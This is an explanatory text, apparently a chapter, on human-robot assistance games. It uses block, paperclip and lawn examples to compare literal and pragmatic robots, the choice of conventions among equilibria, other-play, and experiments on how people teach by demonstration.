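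In their block game, the person places one last block, then the robot places one. The goal is "wide" if both blocks belong at the side and "tall" if one belongs at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

Let b be the robot's initial belief that the goal is wide. For a wide shape, H0 always builds at the side. For a tall one, she can start with either block, so she builds at the side half the time. If R1 sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

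b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

This ceiling on R1's belief is below 1 for any b below 1. R1 builds for whichever goal it assigns the higher probability, so the person needs to raise its belief in her goal above 1/2. The ceiling equals 1/2 when b = 1/3, so if b is smaller, even her most convincing move can't raise the belief that far.

The ceiling arises whenever every good move for one goal is also a good move for another. If the wide goal has k equally good moves and the tall one has m, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). With one good move for the wide shape and ten for the tall shape, the robot would be stuck only if b were below 1/11, because a person with ten choices would seldom have picked that one. When the two goals have the same good moves, the robot learns nothing. This happens with the first block in the game, because both shapes need it and the person doesn't care where it goes.

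### How noise breaks the tie

Although H2 knows how R1 will respond, she has no reason to choose one move over the other if R1 always takes its best action. At b = 1/4, they end up with the tall shape whichever block she places, which is worth 2 to her if she wants it and 0 if she wants the wide one. She can therefore choose at random. R3 would then learn nothing from her choice and would also build the tall shape, so the rounds have stopped at an equilibrium. The pair earns 1.5 on average, whereas a pair that always built the right shape would earn 2.

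Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by having H2 expect R1 to make mistakes. With β = 1 for R1 and b = 1/4, the arithmetic is:

| Her block | R1's belief in "wide" | R1 slips | Worth if she wants wide | Worth if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the side | 2/5 | 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| on top | 0 | 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A "slip" means choosing the action that R1 values less. R1 slips often after a block is placed at the side, because it then only slightly favours the tall shape. If the person wants the wide shape, a slip is her only chance of getting it, so she builds at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she does better to make the robot certain, so she builds on top. Each goal now leads to a different move, so R3 can tell the goals apart.

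R3's certainty depends on how reliably she follows those values. If R3 assumes β = 2 for her, a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 25% to 55%, which is enough for it to build the right thing. The belief reaches 86% with β = 5 and 99% with β = 10. R1's belief in the wide shape could never get above 40%.

The amount of noise in R1 also matters. When R1's β is 20, it slips so rarely after a block at the side that one of the woman's moves is worth only about 0.0007 more than the other, and she would need a β in the thousands to act on the difference consistently. When R1's β is near zero, it chooses almost at random, and either move is worth about 1 to a woman who wants the tall shape. As in the navigation experiment, the signal is clearest when the imagined partner is somewhat noisy. The designer has to choose that noise, and a woman who doesn't expect the robot to slip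 doesn't have this reason to prefer one block.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's theorem covers games that meet the two conditions for stopping at level 3. Each goal must have its own signal, and sending that signal must not reduce the pair's reward. They call the second condition zero-cost pedagogy, and they call games that meet both conditions action-separable.

The block game passes this test. A side block followed by another side block earns 2 for the wide shape, and a top block followed by a side block earns 2 for the tall one. A fully informed robot couldn't earn more for either shape.

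Each goal has its own signal, so R3 can identify the goal after one action if the players are rational enough. Because signaling doesn't reduce the payoff, the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair of strategies can do better, so this one is a Nash equilibrium, as the best pair in a common-payoff game always is. The QMDP shortcut is also exact in these games, because its assumption that uncertainty ends after one move holds.

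The procedure for finding the signals goes through every combination of a goal, a human action and a robot action, so its running time is proportional to |Θ| × |A^H| × |A^R|. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, that is about a thousand combinations. The coordinator who plans over beliefs would have to consider 10¹⁰ × 10, or a hundred billion, combinations in every round. The procedure also needs the reward an informed pair could get, which an ordinary planner can compute for one goal at a time. It checks both conditions as it runs and stops if two goals share a signal or if a signal reduces the pair's reward, so a designer finds out whether the theorem applies.

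Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method on the block game by calculating R1's and R3's beliefs for a range of priors and levels of noise. R1's belief levelled off at the predicted 2b/(1 + b), which is just under 2% for a prior of 1%. At the same prior, R3 came close to certainty once the person was rational enough. These calculations confirm the algebra for two goals and two moves, but they involved no human participants, so they don't show whether people facing those blocks would choose as H2 does.

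### Outside the class

The requirement for separate signals severely limits the class. Each goal needs at least one action that no other goal uses, so the person must have at least as many actions as there are goals. A person can plausibly have that many when choosing between two shapes or four drinks, but not when building the Minecraft houses, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and far fewer places to put the next block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the term "split leverage" for cases where several goals share a best action, so that the action rules out some goals and leaves others. They suggest extending the method over several moves but have not done so.

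A game can reach equilibrium after one round of best response even if it doesn't meet the conditions, as the paperclip game did with only three actions for infinitely many values of θ.

More rounds may help in other games. In simulations, *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) found that signallers and receivers who reasoned most deeply about each other earned roughly 16% to 25% more than the pair that reasoned least. Considering their joint payoff made a bigger difference than reasoning more deeply. At the same depth, players who considered it earned up to twice as much as players in a rival model. Even at the shallowest depth, these players reached 78% of the best possible payoff in one condition and 64% in the other.

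In a large game, each reply may take a long training run. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained all the levels at the same time instead of one after another. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. The agents played competitively with partners they had not trained with, including a bot designed to play like a person, and did better when the researchers trained a further best response alongside the levels.

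But in some games the players get stuck, however many rounds they go through. Suppose the lawn is wet, so that the woman loses 0.1 by walking on it, and the robot with the parcel starts with a belief of 0.8 that the grass is fine. Its crossing is again worth 1 if the grass is fine and −1 if it isn't. A woman who thinks only about her own walk keeps to the pavement in either case, so R1 learns nothing from seeing her there and crosses. If the grass is fine, R1 already does what H2 wants, so she stays on the pavement. If the grass is off limits, she can't stop the robot, because stepping onto the lawn would only persuade it that the grass is fine. She takes the pavement in both cases, so R3 also learns nothing and crosses, and the pair averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

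They could do better if she walked on the grass whenever it was fine and the robot went round whenever she stayed on the pavement. Their average payoff would then be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Noise in R1 doesn't lead them to these strategies. With β = 1, R1 crosses 73% of the time after seeing her on the grass and 65% after seeing her on the pavement. When the grass is fine, walking on it therefore gains her about 0.085 because the robot crosses more often, which is less than the 0.1 she loses by getting her shoes wet. Another round changes nothing, since the robot will cross anyway and she still has no reason to leave the pavement.

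## Several equilibria and the choice of a convention

On the wet lawn, the woman and the robot got stuck in one equilibrium although the game had a better one. In other games the equilibria are equally good, or nearly so, but the players will still fail if they follow different ones.

The blue and red buttons are the simplest case, since pressing blue can mean either object as long as both players use the same code. If she uses one code and the robot uses the other, it fetches the wrong object every time, which is worse than picking at random. Fisac and colleagues say that nothing guarantees a unique equilibrium in general, and they leave the choice between equilibria as an open question. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had similarly written that "optimal policy pairs are only part of the story" and, in a footnote, left the case of several equally good pairs to future work.

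The philosopher David Lewis studied such codes in *Convention* (1969). *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) summarises his definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. "Self-sustaining" means that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it, so a convention is an equilibrium. "Among alternatives" means that another regularity would also have worked, such as driving on the left instead of the right.

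Nine years earlier, the economist Thomas Schelling had asked how people coordinate without a convention to follow. In his best-known example, two friends lose each other in New York and each must guess where the other will go. Schelling argued that people look for an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Noon is a focal point for the meeting time, although the payoffs would be the same at 2:47.

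### Other equilibria of the paperclip game

In the best equilibrium of the paperclip game, the woman makes staples to ask for staples. In the reversed convention, she makes staples to ask for paperclips. The robot answers two staples with 90 paperclips, two paperclips with 90 staples, and one of each with 50 of each. Her options are then worth:

- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ
- one of each: 51
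- two paperclips: 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ

She makes two paperclips if θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), two staples if it is above 49/88 (about 0.557), and one of each in between. When the robot sees two paperclips, it infers that θ averages about 0.22, so its best reply is 90 staples. Its other two replies are also best replies, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

A third equilibrium, the two-action convention, comes up below. The table compares all three.

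| | Best convention | Reversed convention | Two-action convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to 2 staples | 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 90 staples |
| Reply to 1 of each | 50 of each | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
| Reply to 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 90 paperclips |
| Her cutoffs | 41/92 and 51/92 | 39/88 and 49/88 | 1/2 |
| Average total | 69.27 | 68.28 | 69.00 |

The pair averages only about 1 less under the reversed convention than under the best one. The robot's batches are worth 67.78 in both, so the whole loss comes from her own two items, which under the reversed convention are usually the kind she likes less. All six ways of assigning the three batches to her three actions are equilibria, with averages between 68.28 and 69.27.

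She loses far more when she and the robot follow different conventions. Suppose she follows the best convention and the robot follows the reversed one. If θ = 0.1, she makes two staples and gets 90 paperclips from the robot, for a total value of 10.8 instead of 82.8. The average over all values of θ is 24.80, less than half of the 51.50 she would get from a robot that ignored her. Each player is playing its part in an equilibrium, so neither has reasoned badly.

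### Actions that nobody takes

In the two-action convention, the robot treats one paperclip and one staple as a request for 90 paperclips. Making one of each is then worth 1 + 90θ to her. Making two paperclips is worth 92θ, which is more whenever θ is above 1/2, and making two staples is worth 92(1 − θ), which is more whenever θ is below 1/2. She therefore never has a reason to make one of each, so she never discovers that the robot would misunderstand her if she did.

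Nash equilibrium allows this because the robot's strategy only has to maximize its average payoff. The robot's reply to an action the human never takes doesn't affect that average, so even a bad reply is allowed. For example, suppose the robot could also make nothing. It could respond that way to an even demonstration, which she never gives, and still be in equilibrium, even though making 50 of each would be worth 50 whatever θ was.

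Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions, called refinements, to exclude such cases. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the robot must have a belief about θ after every action, including unused ones. That belief must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and the robot's reply must be the best one given the belief. This excludes the robot that makes nothing, because making nothing is not the best reply under any belief about θ.

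But the refinement does not exclude the two-action convention. After an unused action, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, so the robot may hold any belief about θ. Each of the three batches is the best reply to some such belief, so the refinement permits all of them. It restricts the reversed convention even less, because she uses all three actions there.

A designer could try to remove unused actions by assuming that the woman sometimes slips, but whether this works depends on the kind of slip. If she slips by ignoring the robot, it answers an even demonstration with the even batch, as in the best equilibrium, and the two-action convention no longer holds.

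Suppose instead that she is noisily rational about the total, including what the robot will do, as in the model of Fisac and colleagues. With θ = 0.6, one of each is worth 55.0 to her and two paperclips are worth 55.2, so at β = 1 she makes one of each 45% of the time. With θ = 0.4, one of each is worth 37.0 and two staples are worth 55.2, so she almost never makes one of each. An even demonstration is now a sign that she prefers paperclips because the robot treats it as one, so the odd reading is self-confirming.

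### Choosing by payoff

The most obvious way to choose an equilibrium is to take the one with the highest payoff. In the paperclip game this gives a unique answer, provided that both players do the calculation and each expects the other to do it. It doesn't settle the choice between the two codes for the buttons, because either code always gets the right object and so their payoffs are equal.

Economists have developed more elaborate selection rules for games in general. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a 1988 procedure by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten to get a single prediction for each of 1,487 games, one of which had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. The procedure chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is better than every alternative for all players, in 328 games. It chose a risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safer choice for a player unsure what the other will do, about three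 times as often.

Harsanyi's tracing procedure starts from a guess about how the players will act and follows the equilibria of a series of modified games until it reaches an equilibrium of the real one. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) studies a version that starts with both players choosing at random and gradually gives the payoffs more weight. Such rules are useful to an analyst who needs one prediction per game. But a woman in a kitchen won't run the procedure, and when two codes are equally good, the payoffs provide no basis for choosing between them.

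### Choosing what stands out

Players can select an equilibrium by salience only if something stands out to both of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several accounts of how people find it. In some, each player predicts what the other will pick. In others, known as team reasoning, each player asks what the two of them should do as a group.

In an assistance game, the person's ordinary way of doing the task can serve as the focal point. In the block game, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac begin their chain of reasoning with an expert who ignores the robot, and they describe her as the implicit model of salience that both players use to break ties. As a result, a block at the side comes to mean the wide shape.

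The same starting point rules out the reversed convention in the paperclip game. An expert who likes staples makes staples, the robot learns to respond by making staples too, and she then has no reason to reverse the convention. But this starting point doesn't settle how the robot should read an even demonstration, which an expert gives with probability zero. The designer also needs the assumption about slips to settle that.

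It also fails when the signals have no use of their own. A woman working alone has no reason to press either button, so her ordinary behaviour favours neither code. Colour favours one code, which most people would use at once. The robot will use it too if its designers have told it that a blue button goes with a blue object.

### Agreeing beforehand

The players can also agree on a code. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* discusses such imposed conventions, or social laws, as one of the main ways to coordinate agents that share a payoff. An agreement on an equilibrium has to be taught, but it needs no enforcement, because neither player gains by breaking it alone.

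An online community of players of the card game Hanabi publishes and teaches a system of conventions that give hints extra meanings. Fukushima and Puphal analysed 425 games from the site where this community plays, which gives a rare measurement of what taught conventions can do. For each card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail if every hint had only its literal meaning. On average, the real plays failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, a difference that Fukushima and Puphal call the convention gap. For five levels of trained AI agents, the gap ranged from under 2 points to about 22.

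People and agents differed most over hints that touch one card to give information about another. When such a hint was about color, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for the most advanced agents. Those agents still scored 24.2 on average, compared with 18.5 for people, so a richer code doesn't guarantee better play.

A shared system is also less useful with a partner who hasn't learned it. *The Convention Gap* (2026) found a gap of 26.2 points in human pairs and 16.4 points when people played with an AI, though the two groups of people may have differed in other ways.

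### A robot that announces its rule

The woman doesn't need to negotiate with the robot if it tells her how it will respond to each demonstration. In the paperclip game, a card with three lines would be enough. After reading it, she has an ordinary decision to make, and the designer can choose the response rule that leads to the highest total, 69.27. The card also covers the even demonstration, so the robot can't interpret it in an unusual way that she never discovers. She has good reason to believe the card, since a robot that shares her payoff has nothing to gain by misleading her.

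This approach uses a freedom that game theorists don't usually have. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that we are building one of the players to benefit the other, so the appropriate solution concepts may differ from the usual ones.

The robot's rule may be too long to write on a card. If she made three pairs of items before the robot replied, the card would need 27 lines. The Minecraft assistant's rule was a neural network and a search procedure, which nobody could summarise on any card. An announcement also depends on a convention that the two already share, the language on the card.

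### Learning the other player's code

If the game is repeated, the players can discover each other's code by trial and error. This is easy for the woman in the paperclip game. She makes two staples and sees from the batch that arrives whether the robot follows the best convention or the reversed one.

The robot has a much harder time identifying the convention. With a uniform prior, the human makes two staples with probability 44.6% in the best convention and 44.3% in the reversed one, so the robot learns almost nothing about which one she is using by watching her. It would need some sign of whether she liked the batch, but in the formal game it never sees the reward.

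In other tasks, the person's movements do reveal the convention. *MultiNash-PF* (2024) describes a robot and a person who have to swap places without colliding. The robot computes both ways of passing. At first the person's path is about equally far from each, so the robot doesn't choose between them. Two time steps later the path is closer to the one in which both yield to the right, so the robot also yields to the right.

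If both players adapt at once, they may keep missing each other. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models devise strategies for a game in which two players must pick the same lever, but each sees the levers in a different order. DeepSeek V3.2 proposed starting with lever 1 and, if that failed, copying the other player's last choice. If both players follow this rule as described, they will swap levers every turn and never meet. If each switched only with probability 1/2, they would meet on half of their attempts, because they meet when exactly one of them switches. A household could instead let the robot keep its code while the woman adapts. The paper finds that the models' conventions tend to be consistent but arbitrary, so another model is unlikely to arrive at the same one.

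Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether people and a language model (GPT-5, run in October 2025) could develop a code together. One partner described an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other tried to pick it out from a grid of ten. They played for 50 turns, swapping roles each turn.

| Pair | Accuracy in the first ten turns | Accuracy in the last ten turns |
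|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

The people and the model formed different kinds of code. Human pairs mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater" and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 described the geometry and were still using 56 words at the end. When Jones and colleagues told the model to use short comparisons, as people do, the mixed pairs' messages became as short as those of human pairs, but the mixed pairs were still much less accurate. The team suggests that partners also need similar ways of seeing the figures, which would explain why two copies of one model did so well. Newer models may work better with people, but a high score between two copies of a model would not be evidence that they do.

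### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

A player who doesn't know the other's convention can sometimes choose an action whose payoff doesn't depend on it. Suppose the woman thinks the robot is equally likely to follow the best convention or the reversed one. Making two paperclips is then worth the average of 92θ and 90 − 88θ, which is 45 + 2θ, and making two staples is worth 47 − 2θ. Neither can exceed 47, but making one of each is worth 51 under both conventions, so she should do that whatever her θ is.

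If she will play again, she may prefer to find out which code the robot uses. With θ = 0.9, making two paperclips lowers her payoff by 4.2 on average this time. Once she knows the robot's code, she can get at least 81 in each later game instead of 51. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, built this trade-off into planning. His method adds the state of the players' coordination to the state of the world, so a planner can decide when to take on a coordination problem and when to avoid it.

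*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) trains agents to avoid conventions that a stranger could not guess. Its first example is a game with ten levers, in which two strangers get a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1, but agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers. If both players pick among the nine at random, their expected reward is 1/9, or about 0.11. Strangers should instead choose the tenth lever and get 0.9, because it is the only one that both can identify from the rewards alone.

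Their algorithm, other-play, finds this answer by relabelling the game. It looks for the pair of strategies (π₁, π₂) that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the shared payoff and φ runs over the symmetries of the game, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. A code that depends on arbitrary labels scores badly, because its relabelled partner uses a different code.

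The paperclip game has one such symmetry, which swaps paperclips with staples and θ with 1 − θ. The swap leaves both the best convention and the reversed one unchanged, so other-play picks the better of the two. It rejects some other codes, such as one in which she makes one of each to ask for staples and two staples to ask for the even batch. That code averages 69.03 with a partner who shares it but only 37.39 with a relabelled partner, for a score of 53.21.

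Other-play can't select a code for the buttons. Swapping the buttons leaves the payoffs unchanged, so half of the relabelled partners use the opposite code, and the robot fetches the right object half the time. If the designers allow only swaps that change the colors of the buttons and objects together, both codes remain possible and give the same payoff.

In Hanabi, other-play agents scored higher with independently trained partners than agents that had only practised with themselves. Hu and colleagues also report higher scores with human partners, though they call those results preliminary. Their proof that other-play is the best learning rule assumes that the players share no meaningful labels, but people usually do share some and use them.

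In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) argue that preventing arbitrary conventions is not enough, because players still need something to coordinate around. They train agents to direct their attention to the same salient objects, and report better coordination with unfamiliar partners. In the button example, the salient feature is color, which a robot trained by other-play learns to ignore.

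## What happens when people do not play the equilibrium

A pragmatic robot can misinterpret someone who isn't trying to teach it. Psychologists have tested how far people adapt their behaviour to a learner, mostly by having them teach other people.

### Doing a task and showing it

In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people steered a figure across a small grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow goal tile earned 10 points. White tiles were always safe, but the colours orange, purple and cyan could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Every participant played all eight. Sixty people took part, and the researchers excluded two because of missing data.

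All participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the Do condition played for points worth two cents each. Those in the Show condition also played for points, but they knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The Show condition is therefore close to an assistance game, with a human learner in place of the robot.

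| | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Number of times they returned to a tile | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the Do condition took efficient routes to the goal. People in the Show condition wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth across the border between two safe colours. This last behaviour does not bring them closer to the goal, but it shows a watcher that both colours are safe.

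The two groups earned about the same number of points. A detour over safe tiles only takes extra time, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would give up reward to teach, as the woman in the paperclip game does when she makes one of each.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, the watcher had to learn which of three squares was the goal. Reaching the goal would have revealed it, but people in the Show condition still favoured routes that ruled out the other squares early. They took these routes on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, against 1.05 in the Do condition. They also swerved more on the way to one of the goals, which the researchers' model of teaching had not predicted.

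Ho and colleagues then gave the tile demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm. Overall, it recovered the true rewards better from the Show demonstrations. So a literal robot can benefit when a person teaches, even if it doesn't recognise the teaching.

### Rectangles, lines and beads

Shafto and colleagues found similar behaviour in a game where 18 students taught the position of a rectangle by choosing two points on a board, each of which was then marked as inside or outside the rectangle. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge. Other students saw two inside points and guessed the rectangle. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners.

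That guess is usually much too small if the points are random. On average, two random points in a rectangle are a third of its width and a third of its height apart, so the box between them covers only a ninth of its area.

In a second experiment, Shafto and colleagues tested this kind of mistake with cards showing lines of different lengths. They asked 28 students to pick three of 27 cards to teach somebody the range of lengths, and nearly half picked a short line, a medium one and a long one. Another 84 people saw three cards and judged which other lengths belonged to the set. Some saw a teacher's cards and others saw random ones, and the researchers separately varied what they told people about the source. People accepted the narrowest range when they saw random cards but thought a teacher had picked them, and the widest when they saw a teacher's cards but thought the cards were random.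 The pragmatic and literal robots made the same two errors on the lawn.

In the coloured-tile task, however, expecting to be taught did observers no visible harm. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the 464 recorded demonstrations to new people, who had to say which colours were safe. Demonstrations by people who were trying to show the colours raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them the colours raised the odds by a factor of 1.14, and the researchers found no evidence that this effect depended on whether it was true. This second effect was barely significant, though, and the instruction may have worked just by telling people what to look for.

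In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of beads with a single ten-bead necklace. Their model of a good teacher ranks necklaces higher when they fit fewer wrong sets of patterns. For instance, to teach 000, 11 and 001, it ranks 0000000111, which also fits 13 wrong sets, above 0001100011, which fits 46. People likewise chose simpler necklaces than chance would produce. But the 295 learners in the next experiment did best with necklaces that people had made, better than with the model's. Ham and colleagues suggest that human teachers expect learners to read a necklace from left to right, which the model doesn't account for.

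A pragmatic robot needs a model of the teacher as its likelihood, so omissions like this one matter. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) found that when people taught text patterns by example, their examples came in clusters. A learner that treated each example as an independent draw would miss some of the information they conveyed.

In all these experiments, people believed they were teaching a person or learning from one. They may teach a machine differently, since most of them know less about how machines learn than about how people do.

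### Which mistake costs more

A designer who doesn't know whether the woman will teach can make two mistakes: building a literal robot for a pedagogic person, or a pragmatic robot for an expert. Milli and Dragan prove that the literal robot is the safer mistake in any common-payoff game. If U(person, robot) is the shared payoff, then

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(expert, literal) ≥ U(expert, pragmatic)

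The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic person, so the literal robot can't do better with her.
- The pedagogic person's strategy is, by definition, at least as good with the literal robot as the expert's is.
- The literal robot is the best response to the expert, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with her.

The pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot, so the two do at least as well together as the expert and the literal robot do. When a pragmatic robot is paired with an expert, neither has adapted to the other.

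In the block game, each player has one block left to place and the woman wants either the wide shape or the tall one. Suppose that she wants the wide shape with probability 1/4, that the robot knows this, and that neither player makes mistakes. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with the expert because, when she wants the tall shape, she begins with the block at the side half the time. The robot takes this as a request for the wide shape and puts its own block at the side too.

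Besides ranking the two mistakes, a designer has to consider how likely each one is. If a fraction p of people are pedagogic, the pragmatic robot averages 1.25 + 0.75p in this game, which beats the literal robot's 1.50 whenever p is above 1/3. If only one person in ten wants the wide shape, that threshold rises to 78%. The literal robot suits a designer who mainly wants to avoid the worst case, but the pragmatic one may do better if there is good evidence that most users teach.

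The same proof works for any two adjacent levels of reasoning further up the hierarchy. A robot that reasons one level too deeply for its user never does better than one that reasons one level too shallowly. The two can do equally well, as in the paperclip game, where the literal and pragmatic robots make the same batches, so choosing the wrong one doesn't affect the result.

### The tile players and two robots

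Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from the tile experiment. Each robot starts by assigning a probability of 1/8 to each reward function, updates these probabilities as it watches, and guesses the most probable function at the end. Guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

The literal robot assumes noisily rational choice. The pragmatic robot uses the model of teaching from the 2018 study by Ho and colleagues, in which a demonstrator's reward for each step is

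points from the tile + κ × (rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

The number κ sets how much she cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan used the parameter values that Ho and colleagues had found gave the best qualitative match to human demonstrations.

When simulated people followed these models exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with people who taught, as the theory predicts. With the real participants it did not. The pairings came out in this order, from most to least accurate:

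1. Show participants with the literal robot
2. Show participants with the pragmatic robot
3. Do participants with the literal robot
4. Do participants with the pragmatic robot

The difference between the top two was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that the literal robot is better with people who are trying to teach. But they also don't support the pragmatic robot, even though this condition should have favoured it. The difference between the two mistakes was significant and in the direction the theorem predicts.

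Milli and Dragan suspected that many people in the Show condition were teaching only some of the time, or not at all. When they fitted both models to each person, the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the Do participants, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of the Show participants. They then simulated less consistent teachers.

| Simulated teachers | Pragmatic robot's accuracy |
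|---|---|
| All mix teaching and plain task behaviour equally, step by step | 97% |
| Each mixes them in proportions fitted to one real participant | 90% |
| 70% of demonstrations teach and the rest do not | 90% |

The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed, so differences between people hurt the pragmatic robot more. These differences also hurt the pragmatic robot more than a moderate amount of plain task behaviour did when everyone shared it equally.

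This explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan point out that a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so real people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. The researchers did notice one departure, the swerving in the simpler experiment. They consider the stronger reason to prefer the literal robot to be that it held up better against departures its designers had not foreseen. They suggest putting effort into robots that people find easy to teach, instead of robots that rely on a detailed theory of teaching.

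The evidence comes from one small grid and one model of teaching, so a better model might reverse the ranking of the two robots. The demonstrations were also recorded, so participants never saw how either robot responded and could not adapt their demonstrations to it.

### A better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to fix this by giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people, a mixture of teaching and plain task behaviour. The mixture predicted the Show participants far better than either pure model did, but it did not improve the robot's guesses.

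They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. In a kitchen version of their example, nine visitors each choose a drink. Of the three who prefer coffee, two take coffee and one takes water. Of the six who prefer tea, four take tea and two take water. The robot can use either of two models, which make the same predictions for the visitors who prefer coffee.

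| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A tea lover takes tea | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A tea lover takes water | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A coffee lover takes coffee | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A coffee lover takes water | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the recorded frequencies exactly and makes the nine choices four times as probable as model B does. Under both models, a visitor who takes coffee or tea reveals her preference, so only the three who take water are in doubt. With equal priors, model A gives each of them a 1/2 chance of preferring tea and model B gives 2/3. The probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³ = 0.125 under model A and (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148 under model B. (The published proof has one factor of 2/3 too many in the last product.)

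Model B does better here because two errors cancel. It overestimates how often tea lovers take water, while the equal priors underestimate how many visitors love tea. With the correct prior of 2/3 for tea, model A scores 0.148 and model B scores 0.128.

A correct prior would not always remove the problem, because a model can also gain predictive accuracy from details unrelated to preferences, such as which mug a visitor picks up. In the tile experiment, the equal priors were correct because every participant played all eight reward functions, so the pragmatic robot's difficulty presumably came from its model of the teacher.

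### What she can make the robot do

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy of this kind is not the only thing that matters, because a pragmatic robot responds more to the person's cues, and so gives her more control over the result, even if its model of her is wrong.

In the block game with the same prior of 1/4, a woman who wants the wide shape can't get it from the literal robot, because its belief that she wants it never rises far enough. The pragmatic robot builds it for her if she places her block at the side, whether she is teaching or not. An expert who wants the tall shape but happens to begin at the side loses out with the pragmatic robot. She gets the wrong shape once but can begin on top next time, while the woman with the literal robot has no better move.

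Both sides are right about this game, because Milli and Dragan compare what people earn if they keep their habits, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask what a person could achieve if she knew how the robot would respond. Her control helps her little until she learns which block means which shape.

However, the example is a weaker argument for pragmatic inference than it looks, because a robot that ignored the woman and always built at the side would give her exactly the same control. The pragmatic robot also places its block at the side whether she puts hers at the side to ask for the wide shape or on top to ask for the tall one.

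Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's theorem about action-separable games is stronger support. In every such game, whatever the woman's goal, one of her moves gets her the best possible result from a pragmatic robot that assumes perfect rationality. In other games, they have not proved that she gains control, and sometimes she gains none. In the wet lawn example, the pragmatic robot crossed the forbidden grass whatever she did, just as the literal one did.

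Milli and Dragan have a theorem about all common-payoff games, a test on recorded human behaviour, and simulations that explain some of the result. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have a theorem about a narrow class of games and a calculated example. Neither side has let people use both robots long enough to learn how the robots respond, which a test of control would need.

### When the prior is wrong

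The equal priors in the tile experiment also helped the literal robot. In the block game, suppose the designers think only 10% of people want the wide shape, but half do. The literal robot ends up with the tall shape every time. A pragmatic robot that assumes the woman makes no mistakes ignores the prior, because it treats her block as a certain sign of the shape she wants.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
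|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot now does better even with the expert. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, because the last line of their proof holds only if the literal robot is the best response to the expert, and a literal robot with the wrong prior is not. In this game, the pragmatic robot does better with experts whenever more than a third of people want the wide shape and the literal robot's prior for it is below a third.

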